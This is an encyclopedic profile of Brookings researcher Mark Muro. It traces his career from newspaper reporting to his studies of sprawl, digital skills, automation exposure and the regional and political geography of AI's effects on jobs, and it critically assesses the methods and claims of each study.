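# Mark Muro: career, collaborators and research on technology, work and place

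## From newspapers to Brookings: Muro's career

Mark Muro is an American policy researcher who studies how new technology changes work, and where in the country those changes fall. He is a senior fellow at Brookings Metro, the research program on cities and regions at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs cite him because his reports take up something a single national forecast can't settle: which kinds of workers, in which places, a technology reaches first. In his current biography the Brookings Institution picks out three of them, *Digitalization and the American workforce*, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* and *What jobs are affected by AI?*

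These reports divide the country by work and by geography. An occupation is a kind of job, such as payroll clerk, made up of tasks such as checking time sheets. A metropolitan area, or metro, is a city and the surrounding counties tied to it by commuting. Muro is an advocate as well as an analyst. He mostly advocates place-based policy, meaning public spending or rules aimed at particular regions rather than at individuals or industries wherever they are. In recent years he has advocated the federal Regional Tech Hubs program and his own proposal for "growth centers" outside the leading technology cities.

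### Newspapers and the Southwest

Muro graduated from Harvard College in 1982 and earned a master's degree in American studies at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked as a staff reporter at The Boston Globe and as an editorial writer at The Arizona Daily Star. Brookings gives no dates for the master's or either newspaper job. The Org's *Mark Muro*, a profile on a website of company organization charts, lists both degrees as literature. The Brookings version seems safer. Neither source lists a degree in economics, though his later reports rely heavily on labor statistics.

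Around 2000 Muro was also writing about land, water and the limits of growth for High Country News, which covers the American West. He reported on scientists who had counted clams in the Colorado River delta and concluded that the delta had lost 95 percent of its biological richness since Hoover Dam was built. He covered a failed deal in which Arizona's parks agency offered a ranching family $9 million to keep its land in the San Rafael Valley whole. He also wrote about the Tohono O'odham tribe's hope of recovering the side of a sacred mountain that a 1917 survey had placed outside its main reservation. After the November 2000 elections he covered the defeat of two ballot measures to tighten growth controls in Arizona and Colorado. The Colorado measure would have made towns map their future growth and ask voters to approve any changes.

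None of this is about technology. How places grow, though, and who gets to decide, stayed his subject for most of the next decade.

### The Morrison Institute and *Five Shoes*

His first research post was at the Morrison Institute for Public Policy, an Arizona State University center that does policy research for the state. The Org dates his time there from 2000 to 2002. He was there by October 2001, when the institute published *Five Shoes Waiting to Drop on Arizona's Future*, the fourth in a yearly series for Arizona's policymakers. Mary Jo Waits, who directed the project, wrote it with Muro and Tina Valdecanas, its senior research analysts. The chapters are unsigned, so it is unclear which parts Muro wrote.

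The "shoes" were trends that the team expected to hurt the state if nobody acted: competition for skilled workers, poor schooling for young Latinos, weak civic leadership, a tax system full of holes, and "A Fuzzy Economic Identity." The chapter with that last title, about the difference between having technology jobs and having a technology economy, is the closest to Muro's later work.

Arizona's electronics and aerospace manufacturers employed about 103,000 people in 1999, which made the industry 2.3 times as concentrated there as in the nation as a whole, but Waits and colleagues saw two problems. First, Arizona had built up clusters of technology firms in only four of 14 sectors: electronic components, aircraft, space vehicles and navigational equipment. State strategy had focused on software, plastics and bioscience for ten years, yet Arizona still had less than its share of the country's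 jobs in all three. Second, Intel, Raytheon and Motorola ran factories in Arizona but typically did their research elsewhere, so the people who decided what to make next lived in other states.

The factories paid an average of $49,071 a year, compared with $18,784 in retail, but they employed one worker in twenty, while retail employed one in seven. The team also relayed a warning from Michael Crow, then at Columbia University, that Arizona was not among the top 30 locations investing in the science-based fields, such as artificial intelligence, that were likely to produce fast job growth.

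The institute had also polled the public. Thirty-nine percent of respondents chose technology as the field they hoped Arizona would lead in, but only 19 percent thought the state would be known for it; 38 percent expected tourism and 27 percent real estate. The institute surveyed about 400 residents at a time, with a margin of error of five percentage points, so the 20-point gap is too wide to be sampling error. However, the poll measured how Arizonans saw their state's reputation and is little evidence of the industry's prospects.

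The team advised Arizona to choose a few things to be great at, then use its universities, talent recruitment and quality of life to support them. This advice is less well supported than the diagnosis. It relies on the example of Austin, Texas, which had chosen to focus on information technology and quality of life two decades earlier, and one successful city can't show how many others tried the same thing and failed.

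### Brookings, and a succession of titles

According to The Org, Muro joined Brookings in 2002. The Org is a weak source and is wrong on at least one point, since it gives him his later titles from his first day. But other documents support the year fairly well, placing his arrival between October 2001, when he was still at the Morrison Institute, and December 9, 2002, when a Brookings news release announced a report on Missouri, *Growth in the Heartland* (2002). The report's acknowledgments list a research team of Bruce Katz, Amy Liu, Muro and Kurt Sommer.

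The unit he joined was then called the Center on Urban and Metropolitan Policy. Katz had founded it in 1996 to give decision-makers research on how cities and their suburbs were changing. In July 2004 Brookings made it a full program, named the Metropolitan Policy Program, and it is now called Brookings Metro. It has always combined research with recommendations.

When Muro presented the findings of *Back to Prosperity* (Muro 2004) to Pennsylvania's planners that November, his title slide listed him as a senior policy analyst. By October 2006 Anne Ravana of the Bangor Daily News was quoting him as "a policy director," so he was promoted sometime in those two years. As policy director, he managed the program's public policy analysis and led key research projects, according to *Mark Muro*, a profile from about 2010 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington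 think tank.

That profile lists him as a "fellow." *Mark Muro, M.A*, another profile from about the same time, already lists him as a "senior fellow," the senior research rank at Brookings. A December 2012 staff page gives both titles, "Senior Fellow and Policy Director" (Brookings Institution, 2012). Fellows publish under their own names, and Brookings attributes the views in a report to its authors alone.

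Muro appears to have kept both titles into the COVID-19 pandemic, based on Coursalytics' *Mark Muro*, a biography that covers his work on the pandemic recession. His current Brookings biography and the author note on ProMarket's *Mark Muro* list him only as a senior fellow. Neither page gives a date or reason for the change.

### State reports, 2002 to 2007

In his first five years at Brookings, Muro worked mainly on long reports about sprawl in individual states. The team found that Missouri's urbanized area grew by 35 percent between 1982 and 1997, while the state's population grew by 9.7 percent. They argued that thinly spread building raises the cost of roads, sewers, schools and police, and leaves poor families farther from jobs.

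Pennsylvania was a harsher case because its older communities were losing residents. The Brookings Institution's *Back to Prosperity* (2003) argued that the state could not compete for knowledge industries while its cities and towns declined. In the slides from his 2004 talk, Muro reported that cities had lost 4.8 percent of their population in the 1990s while the outer townships grew by 11.8 percent. Between 1993 and 2000, property values fell by 11.3 percent in the cities and rose by 17 percent in those townships. He wanted Pennsylvania to revive its State Planning Board, tie grants to land-use plans and put reinvestment in older communities first. Under Governor Ed Rendell, a reconstituted board had just held its first meeting.

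Muro reported that Pennsylvania urbanized 3.9 acres for every new resident between 1982 and 1997, compared with 0.6 nationally, and that only Wyoming had a higher ratio. This ratio reflects slow population growth as well as sprawl, so a state that gains very few residents will score badly even if it builds modestly. Critics disputed the cause of the slow growth. Gamrat and Montarti, writing for the Allegheny Institute, blamed expensive and poorly performing schools, high taxes and regulation, and predicted that most of the Brookings proposals would do little or nothing. Muro's figures show that decline and sprawl occurred together, but not whether Brookings or its critics were right about the cause.

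In a 2004 literature review, Muro and Robert Puentes, a Brookings colleague, tried to strengthen the economic case for denser building. Steuteville (2004), in *If governments throughout the US required more*, summarized estimates that compact development nationwide would save $110 billion, or 11 percent, on road-building over 25 years, plus $12.6 billion on water and sewers and about $4 billion a year on running services. Puentes (2004), in *Investing in a Better Future*, his slides on the same work, acknowledged that most of the studies projected costs from models and did not examine what governments had spent, that researchers had no consistent definition of "compact," and that few academic studies connected the shape of a city to its job growth.

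The 2006 Maine report drew the most visible attention after its publication. GrowSmart Maine, a nonprofit that campaigns on growth and land use, commissioned it for $450,000. Donnelly (2006), in *Article on "Charting Maine's Future*," described a three-day road trip arranged so that Muro could see the "unvarnished" state. Ravana reported that Brookings proposed a $190 million bond fund for land conservation and tourism, paid for by raising the lodging tax from 7 to 10 percent, and a $200 million fund for research and development in promising fields such as forest products and biotechnology. A commission would look for up to $100 million in government savings. The Press Herald of Portland later recalled that no publication was cited as often over the next few years. That is good evidence that people paid attention to the report, but it doesn't show whether the report helped Maine's economy.

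In Massachusetts, the emphasis of Muro's work moved from land to industry. He is the first author listed on *Reconnecting Massachusetts Gateway Cities* (2007), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Boston think tank MassINC of 11 old mill towns, including Lowell, Springfield and New Bedford. Between 1970 and 2005, Greater Boston added 467,000 jobs, a 51 percent increase, while the 11 cities together lost more than 11,000. Boston's share of the state's high-technology firms rose from 53 to 60 percent between 1991 and 2004, while the 11 cities' share fell from 8.1 to 6.3 percent. The study attributes this to knowledge industries' tendency to cluster in small areas. It also argues that the imbalance hurt Boston by driving up house prices and making it harder for firms to hire.

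Their remedies were fairly conventional: steadier state aid in return for better-run city governments, more education and training, and stronger links to the wider economy through local colleges, rail and the internet. They also argued that other places were falling behind a successful technology metro, and that the gap harmed both sides. This diagnosis lasted, and Muro would later make the same case about the whole country.

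### The Mountain West and industry clusters

From about 2008, Muro again wrote about the interior West. With Rob Lang he wrote *Mountain Megas*, a Brookings report on the region's big new metropolitan areas and the help they should seek from Washington. He then contributed to Brookings Mountain West, a partnership between Brookings and the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

One product was *Structurally Unbalanced*, a January 2011 brief on Arizona's budget published jointly with Muro's old employer, the Morrison Institute. Matthew Murray, an economist at the University of Tennessee, was the lead author, and Muro was one of four co-authors. The brief distinguishes a cyclical deficit, which comes with a recession and goes away with the recovery, from a structural deficit, the gap between regular revenue and regular spending that would remain in normal times. For fiscal year 2011, Murray and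 colleagues put Arizona's structural deficit at $2.1 billion, or 21 percent of baseline spending, and its cyclical deficit at $1.2 billion, for a combined shortfall of 33 percent.

They traced the structural part largely to tax cuts that the state had made in most years since 1993. Muro's team at the Morrison Institute had complained about the same lost revenue in *Five Shoes* a decade earlier. The estimate depends on their stated assumption that Arizona would restore most of the spending it had cut since 2008. If the spending cuts proved permanent, the structural deficit would be smaller.

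His other interest in these years was the regional industry cluster, a group of related firms, suppliers and institutions, such as universities, that benefit from being near one another. The idea had recurred in *Five Shoes* and the Maine report, and around 2010 it became the main subject of a Brookings paper, *The New "Cluster Moment"*, which ITIF listed first among his recent publications. Next on the list was a forthcoming brief with Robert Weissbourd on business plans for whole metropolitan areas. By then Muro was also leading the policy side of the Blueprint for American Prosperity, a Brookings initiative on what the federal government should do for metropolitan areas, so he was now addressing his proposals to Congress and federal agencies rather than state governments. In 2014 he put his name to a proposal, *Going Local*, to tie the national laboratories more closely to their regional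 economies.

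## How automation became a research subject: scoring jobs for digital skills and machines

In 2015 Muro was studying which industries make a region prosperous, and by January 2019 he was estimating how much of each worker's job a machine could do. His first step toward the automation work was using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of survey answers from workers in hundreds of occupations. Workers report what they need to know for their jobs and what they do at work, so a researcher can compare a nurse and a welder on the same scale.

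### Advanced industries, 2015

Muro, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *America's Advanced Industries*, wanted to identify the part of the economy where companies turn inventions into products on a large scale. To count as "advanced," an industry had to spend more than $450 per worker on research and development, which put it in roughly the top fifth of industries. Its share of workers in occupations that require a high level of knowledge in science, technology, engineering or math (STEM) also had to exceed the national average of 21 percent. Fifty industries met both criteria: 35 in manufacturing, 12 in services and three in energy. They included carmaking, aerospace, software and oil extraction. In 2013 they employed about 9 percent of American workers and produced 17 percent of the country's output.

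Because the definition sorts whole industries, it excludes Amazon, which official statistics class as a retailer, but includes every maker of car parts, however simple its products. To apply the STEM test, though, the team had to look at the occupations within each industry. Jonathan Rothwell, one of the co-authors, had already developed a way to do this in *The Hidden STEM Economy* (Rothwell 2013), which rated occupations by the STEM knowledge they require and argued that policymakers had overlooked technical workers without a bachelor's degree. He and another co-author, Siddharth Kulkarni, also wrote the 2015 report's *Data and Methods Appendix for America's Advanced Industries* (Rothwell and Kulkarni 2015), so the measurement was probably more their work than Muro's.

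From 1980 to 2013, the advanced industries' output grew by 5.4 percent a year, but they added only about a million jobs, and their share of national employment fell from 11.6 to 8.7 percent. Over the same period, the share of their workers who had never attended college fell from 63 percent to about 25 percent, a loss of 4.5 million jobs for people with a high school diploma or less. Muro and colleagues attributed this to globalization and technological change, without separating the two. They also noted that AI had only recently become good enough to automate nonroutine factory tasks such as quality control.

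A region could attract the industries Muro recommended and still have little to offer many of its workers. When Brookings released the report, it acknowledged this worry in a post that mentioned stagnant wages and public unease about jobs. The team proposed more research, more technical training and stronger regional clusters. Muro was still updating the count of advanced industries in August 2016, using the same definition, according to IndustryWeek's *Brookings' Muro Makes the Case for Advanced Manufacturing*.

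### A digital score for each occupation, 2017

In *Digitalization and the American workforce* (2017), Muro, Sifan Liu, Jacob Whiton and Kulkarni asked how much each job depends on computers, a narrower question about skills. Brookings credited all four without saying who did what, though Muro separately credited Whiton with a chart of how the scores had changed.

The team used O*NET's ratings of how much a worker needs to know about computers and electronics and how far the job involves interacting with computers. O*NET rates each for the level required, from 0 to 7, and its importance to the job, from 1 to 5. The team converted these ratings to a common scale and combined them into one digital score out of 100. Occupations above 60 counted as highly digital and those below 33 as low-digital. An occupation rated 5 for level and 3 for importance on both measures would score about 60. Software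 developers scored 94, registered nurses 55 and construction laborers 17.

To measure change, the team kept the 545 occupations that O*NET had first surveyed between 2002 and 2004 and had updated since 2009. These covered about 91 percent of US employment.

| Digital level of the occupation | Share of jobs, 2002 | Share of jobs, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| High (above 60) | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Medium (33 to 60) | 39.5% | 47.5% |
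| Low (below 33) | 55.7% | 29.5% |

Almost all of the increase in digital scores came from existing occupations becoming more digital, not from people moving into computer jobs. The average score, weighted by employment, rose by 14.9 points, and changes within occupations accounted for 14.6 of them. The score for nurses rose from 38 to 55, for home health aides from 3 to 23, and for tool and die makers from 3 to 51.

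The upward trend is convincing, since scores rose in 517 of the 545 occupations, but its size is less certain. When an occupation crosses a cutoff, everyone in it changes category at once. Financial managers became "highly digital" when their score rose from 41 to 61, while lawyers, at 58, stayed in the middle group. Some of the "2016" scores also come from surveys as old as 2009, which the authors thought would make their estimate of the change conservative. The report is also inconsistent on at least one occupation, computer network support specialists, whose score rises from 61 to 74 in the text but from 81 to 93 in the appendix.

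Muro and colleagues found that workers in highly digital occupations earned $72,896 on average in 2016, compared with $30,393 in low-digital ones. Much of that gap reflects education, so the team also compared occupations that require the same level of schooling. Among these, each extra point of digital score was associated with about $166 more in annual pay in 2002 and $293 more in 2016. This is reasonable evidence that employers pay for computer skills as well as degrees, but it doesn't show that a given worker would earn more after a computer course.

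The evidence on places was weaker. Metros' average digital scores ranged from 47 in San Jose to 36 in Las Vegas and Bakersfield, and metros with higher scores had higher wages. But the team reported in an endnote that this link disappeared once they accounted for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, so a metro's digital score may be little more than a measure of education. The metros that had the most highly digital jobs in 2002 also added them fastest afterward, a finding more relevant to Muro's later growth-center proposals.

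Automation was a side question in the 2017 report. The team compared its digital scores with estimates of how much of each occupation's work machines could do, made by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. By those estimates, machines could do nearly 60 percent of the tasks in low-digital occupations and about 30 percent in highly digital ones. The correlation was only moderate, but Muro now had measures of both digital skills and automation for each occupation.

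### Looking back to 1980 and ahead to AI, 2019

*Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019) centered on McKinsey's estimates. Robert Maxim and Whiton were full co-authors, again with no published division of work, and Ian Hathaway advised on the approach and analysis. Muro discussed the results that February on a Brookings podcast (Brookings, 2019).

The first half of the study covered the spread of computers from 1980 to 2016, using data from the economists David Autor and David Dorn. The team sorted 330 occupations by their main kind of task. Routine tasks follow repeated steps, so a programmer can write them down for a machine; abstract tasks need judgment, and manual tasks need dexterity or dealing with people in person. Computers did not bring mass unemployment, and the economy added 54 million jobs over the period. But jobs and wages grew slowest in the middle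 of the pay scale, among factory and clerical workers, where routine work was most common.

The team then divided the mainland US into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. The zones with the most routine work in 1980 later had the biggest shifts of workers without college degrees into low-paid services such as cleaning, security and food service. The share of these workers in such jobs rose by more than 12 percentage points in Winston-Salem, Chicago and New York, compared with about 4 in Las Vegas and Raleigh. Muro and colleagues often wrote as if automation had caused this, but they also acknowledged that imports and offshoring hit many of the same jobs and places. A correlation across zones can't show how much each contributed.

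For the forward-looking analysis, McKinsey supplied a score for each of about 800 occupations, giving the share of the occupation's current tasks that machines could do with already demonstrated technology. These scores measure exposure, a general term for how far a technology could do an occupation's tasks or how far people already use it for them. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. Payroll clerks scored 87 percent, retail salespeople 47 percent and home health aides 11 percent.

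By this measure, 25 percent of US jobs, or 36 million, had high exposure, meaning that machines could do at least 70 percent of their tasks. Another 36 percent had medium exposure, and 39 percent had low exposure, meaning that machines could do less than 30 percent of their tasks. Only half a percent of the workforce was in occupations that machines could do entirely.

Exposure was highest in food preparation and serving (81 percent), factory production (79 percent) and office support (60 percent). Occupations that don't require a bachelor's degree averaged 55 percent, and those that do averaged 24 percent. The differences between groups of workers followed from the jobs they held:

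- Workers aged 16 to 24 averaged 49 percent, largely because so many worked in food service. Those aged 25 to 54 averaged 40 percent.
- Hispanic workers averaged 47 percent and Black workers 44 percent, compared with 40 percent for white workers and 39 percent for Asian workers.
- Men averaged 43 percent and women 40 percent, although women held 70 percent of the heavily exposed clerical jobs.

### From occupations to places

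McKinsey scored occupations for the country as a whole. To get a score for a county, the team multiplied each occupation's score by its share of local jobs and added up the results:

county score = sum of (occupation's score × its share of the county's jobs)

Here is an invented county with only three occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Share of local jobs | Score × share |
|---|---|---|---|
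| Factory workers | 80% | 0.5 | 40 |
| Shop assistants | 50% | 0.3 | 15 |
| Teachers | 20% | 0.2 | 4 |
| County score | | 1.0 | 59% |

If a neighboring county has the shares of factory workers and teachers reversed, its score is 16 + 15 + 10, or 41 percent. The two scores differ only because the counties have different mixes of jobs. A factory worker counts as 80 percent exposed in both counties, even if one factory is full of robots and the other has none. Muro and colleagues acknowledged this limit, saying they had no good information on which regions would adopt technology faster.

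Their maps showed the highest exposure in manufacturing areas. Indiana (48.7 percent) and Kentucky (48.4 percent) led the states, while New York was lowest at 42.4 percent. Small industrial metros such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina, reached about 55 percent. Among the 100 largest metros, Toledo was near the top at 49 percent and Washington, DC, was lowest at about 40 percent. More educated metros generally had a smaller share of highly exposed jobs.

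The highest and lowest states differ by only about six percentage points, because every state has plenty of shops, offices and restaurants. The maps are more useful for identifying counties and small metros that stand out than for dividing the country into safe and endangered states.

### High scores and jobs that survived

Many jobs with high automation scores have not disappeared. The best-known scores come from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2017), who estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Each of their scores is the probability that computers could take over an occupation, while McKinsey's scores are shares of tasks, so the 47 percent and Muro's 25 percent measure different things.

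*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compares Frey and Osborne's scores with later employment. Frey and Osborne had put the probability of computerization at 97 percent or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. Employment in that group grew by 19 percent in the seven years after they published. It had doubled since 1990, from 0.6 to 1.2 million, despite decades of accounting software.

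This is a serious problem for anyone who reads such scores as forecasts, although the example may be weaker than it looks. According to the source note, the employment figures cover accounting and payroll "services," so they seem to include everyone at firms selling those services and exclude bookkeepers employed elsewhere. Seven years is also a short time to test even a prediction of change "relatively soon."

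Muro and colleagues had anticipated much of the objection. They called their figures an upper bound that described "what is possible—not what is likely," and said they could not count the new jobs that technology would create. As an example, they noted that cash machines took over simple transactions from bank tellers, but banks added services and branches and eventually employed more tellers. They also admitted that their 70 percent cutoff for "high" exposure was mostly arbitrary and that their statistical tests supported a cutoff between 75 and 85 percent. A higher cutoff would have put fewer than 36 million jobs in the group.

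But elsewhere in the report they dropped this caution and wrote that a quarter of American jobs "will be seriously disrupted," which the scores can't establish. They were also imprecise about timing. Some passages tie the exposure to 2030, while the McKinsey work they referred readers to put full adoption no earlier than 2065.

The distinction also affects the policy advice. Muro and his coauthors opposed slowing technology down and proposed more training, a "Universal Adjustment Benefit" for all displaced workers, and help for hard-hit communities. The benefit makes sense even if the scores are poor predictions, because it would go only to people who had lost their jobs. Choosing in advance which regional economies to protect would depend much more on accurate scores.

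The scores are also dated. McKinsey made its estimates in 2017, before there were chatbots that write text and code, and put software developers at 8 percent and management analysts at 4 percent. Muro, Maxim and Whiton did warn that AI might begin to affect better-paid, nonroutine work, and Muro examined that possibility in a November 2019 study based on AI patents.

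## Measuring which workers and places AI affects: patents, task ratings and records of use

In January 2019 Muro expected automation to hurt low-paid workers most. By November he had co-written a study suggesting that AI would affect better-paid workers more. He has changed his mind several times since about which workers are most exposed, mostly because of new data. He first used patents, then OpenAI's ratings of job tasks, and then records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude.

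### Patents matched to job tasks, 2019

McKinsey's scores mixed AI with robots and ordinary software, and they depended on experts' judgments. Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had found a way to measure AI separately. He collected 16,400 patents with terms such as "neural network" in their titles or abstracts, then used an algorithm to extract 8,000 pairs of verbs and objects, such as "diagnose disease." He looked for similar pairs in O*NET's descriptions of what each occupation does. An occupation scored higher the more its tasks overlapped with the patents, and the tasks that mattered most to the job counted more.

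Webb shared his scores with Muro, Whiton and Maxim, who used them in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (2019). The average score is zero, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. Of the 769 occupations, 740 had at least one task that matched a patent. Market research analysts scored 3.03, computer programmers 1.96, registered nurses 0.44 and restaurant cooks –1.37. Workers with bachelor's degrees averaged 0.21, well above those who had only finished high school, and exposure peaked at about the 90th percentile of pay. Men averaged 0.22 and women –0.06, because more women worked in teaching, health support and personal care. Farm and factory jobs scored high, as well as white-collar ones.

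Some of the scores look wrong. Web developers scored slightly below average, far from the score for programmers. Office support scored –0.34, although Muro and colleagues wrote in the same report that AI was increasingly replacing office and phone workers. The most common verbs in the patents included "recognize," "predict" and "detect," which describe the AI of the 2010s much better than they describe chatbots that draft letters.

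In the study's main estimate, 18 percent of jobs, or 25 million, had high exposure, and the authors concluded that the disruption would be "relatively confined." This is the weakest part of the study. To set the cutoff for "high" exposure, they found where McKinsey's 70 percent cutoff fell in the ranking of occupations and set Webb's at the same rank. That largely fixed in advance how many occupations would count as high, so the 18 percent can't show that AI will reach fewer jobs than robots and software.

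### OpenAI's ratings of tasks, 2024

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Muro's next measure covered generative AI. Molly Kinder, a Brookings fellow who studies AI's effects on workers, was the report's first author, followed by senior fellow Xavier de Souza Briggs, Muro and Sifan Liu.

Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, used OpenAI's ratings of whether a model like GPT-4 could cut the time a task takes by at least half. Human annotators and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, made the ratings, which OpenAI then combined into scores for 1,016 occupations. The Brookings team used the middle version of the scores, which assumes that companies will build a moderate amount of extra software around the model.

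They found that more than 30 percent of workers could see at least half of their tasks disrupted, and about 85 percent at least a tenth. Computing, business, finance and engineering scored high, as in the patent study, but clerical work rose from below average to near the top. This raised women's measured exposure, because they hold most of the country's nearly 19 million office support jobs. Thirty-six percent of women and 25 percent of men worked in occupations where AI could save half the time on tasks. Factory and other manual jobs were now among the least exposed.

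The team also compared exposure with union membership and found what they called a "great mismatch." Unions represented only 1 percent of workers in finance, one of the most exposed industries, compared with 10 percent of all workers. Education, with medium exposure and much stronger unions, was the one exception. The mismatch is a solid finding about who could bargain over AI, but it is harder to say whether unions would improve the outcome. The Hollywood writers' union used a strike in 2023 to win limits on how studios use AI, but that is thin evidence because it is a single case and the writers had unusual leverage.

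The ratings are for GPT-4, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026, and Kinder and colleagues said that they had not tried to allow for its successors. The scores therefore probably understate what AI can now do. But Kinder and colleagues also thought that ratings like these often overstate the effect on jobs, because employers may have legal or business reasons not to give a model a task it can do.

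Some evidence suggests that the ratings track real behavior. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite an estimate that the correlation between an occupation's rating and its workers' use of AI is about 0.67. Evidence about employment is more preliminary. In a study of payroll records described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell more for young workers in the more exposed occupations. That fits the ratings, but employment could have fallen for other reasons.

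### Records of Claude use, 2026

Patents and task ratings both concern what AI could do. *The political geography of AI exposure* uses estimates from Anthropic that draw on what people have done with Claude. Muro wrote the paper with Todd Jones, an economist at Mississippi State University, and Shriya Methkupally, a senior research assistant at Brookings Metro.

Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) separated automation, where Claude completes a task with little input, from augmentation, where a person works through the task with it, and gave automation twice the weight. They weighted each occupation's score by its share of local jobs, as Muro had done with McKinsey's scores. In the most exposed Democratic counties, between 14 and 19 percent of workers were in occupations where AI could do the tasks and people already used it more to automate than to augment. Programming and marketing were among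 the most exposed work.

Records of actual use are better evidence than patent titles, but these cover only one company's product. If accountants prefer a rival model, accounting will look less exposed than it is. The double weight is also a judgment, though it makes the measure more relevant to job loss.

### From red counties to blue ones

Muro's maps changed with the measures.

| Measure | Places with high exposure | Places with low exposure |
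|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's automation scores, January 2019 | Indiana, Kentucky, Toledo | New York State, Washington, DC |
| AI patents, November 2019 | San Jose, Bakersfield, Detroit | Las Vegas, El Paso |
| OpenAI's task ratings, 2025 | San Jose, San Francisco, New York City | Las Vegas, Toledo, Fort Wayne |
| Claude use, June 2026 | Manhattan, San Francisco, Seattle's King County | Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming |

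The patent map only partly reversed the earlier pattern. San Jose led the large metros, but Indiana was still the most exposed state because factories also scored high. Muro, Methkupally and Kinder found a full reversal when they applied OpenAI's ratings to local jobs in Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* (2025). AI could change at least half the tasks of 43 percent of workers in San Jose, they found, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. The averages were much closer, at 35 percent for metropolitan areas and 30 percent elsewhere.

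*AI and American Dynamism*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that generative AI overturned the assumptions of the January 2019 report. That is fair, although Muro had begun to revise them himself within the year. He also sees a drawback to low exposure. Rural places may avoid the worst disruption, but Work Shift, a news site about education and jobs, quoted him as worrying that they would miss the technology's benefits too.

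The political map also reversed. In 2019 Muro linked automation to Republican voting in Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide*. Nine of the ten states most exposed to automation had voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Republicans held 46 of the 50 most exposed congressional districts, and Democrats held all 50 of the least exposed. But the gap between the averages was small, with machines able to do 47.5 percent of tasks in Republican districts and 44.7 percent in Democratic ones. Muro acknowledged that it was nearly impossible to separate automation from education and other local conditions, but he still concluded that anxiety about automation appeared to be a "real" factor in voting. His data didn't cover how voters felt, so they couldn't support that conclusion.

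In 2026, Muro and colleagues found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI had voted Democratic in 2024, a high share given that Republicans carry most counties. Exposure was between 13 and 17 percent in places such as Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, DC, area, and between 10 and 11 percent in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. The swing states did not all follow this partisan pattern. Arizona, Georgia and Nevada had all voted for Trump, but Arizona and Georgia were among the 15 most exposed states, while Nevada was last.

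The authors were more careful this time, saying that the correlation did not show causation and that education and other long-standing factors clearly led these places to vote Democratic. But they also wrote that the bluest counties "may become hotbeds of some of the AI era's most agitated voters."

Two Fortune articles drew stronger conclusions. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, argued that Democrats had the most to lose if the backlash turned on local incumbents. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote three weeks later, after candidates backed by New York's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had won a series of primaries. His article, *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, presented the study as a structural explanation for those wins. He applied the 14 to 19 percent range to Manhattan alone, although it covers the whole group of exposed Democratic counties.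 More importantly, Manhattan voted Democratic long before Claude existed, and a county's score can't show whether the people who voted for Mamdani's candidates were exposed workers.

Survey evidence supports that caution. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant among people with the same level of education, and it reversed after they also accounted for occupation and industry. Democrats use AI more because of the jobs they hold. Only the result on fear of losing a job to AI leaves room for a political effect. The parties did not differ measurably on this through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened by early 2026.

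### What happened in the midterms

The November 2026 elections did not really test the prediction about agitated voters. Democrats won the House and Senate, and Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, noted victories in states that Republicans had held for decades, including a Senate seat in Kansas. But a party can only gain seats it doesn't already hold, so Democratic gains will come mostly in Republican territory, however voters in Manhattan or Seattle feel. A proper test would compare exposed counties with similar but less exposed ones, and ask voters there about AI and their jobs.

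The evidence so far is mildly unfavorable to the prediction. AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). People did object to data centers. Mills reported that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, described data centers as a factor in key races. But opposing a nearby building is different from fearing the loss of an office job. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated lawmakers' positions on AI and found that the parties were close on jobs and the economy and far apart only on data centers.

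### Who could find another job

Exposure scores also don't measure how well people can cope with losing their jobs, which may differ between people who are equally exposed. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built an index of this ability, which they call adaptive capacity. Muro and Methkupally joined them in writing the Brookings account of the index, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

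The index has four components, each an average for an occupation:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. People with savings can search longer for a suitable job.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight for large and growing ones.
- **Local density:** how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where people in the occupation live. Dense areas offer more jobs to choose from.
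- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or older, who tend to have more trouble finding new work.

Manning and Aguirre measured how far each occupation was from average on every component, in standard deviations, and gave all four equal weight:

raw score = (savings + skills + density – age) ÷ 4

They then ranked the occupations from 0 to 100, so a score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75 percent of US workers. They used OpenAI's ratings to measure exposure.

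| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
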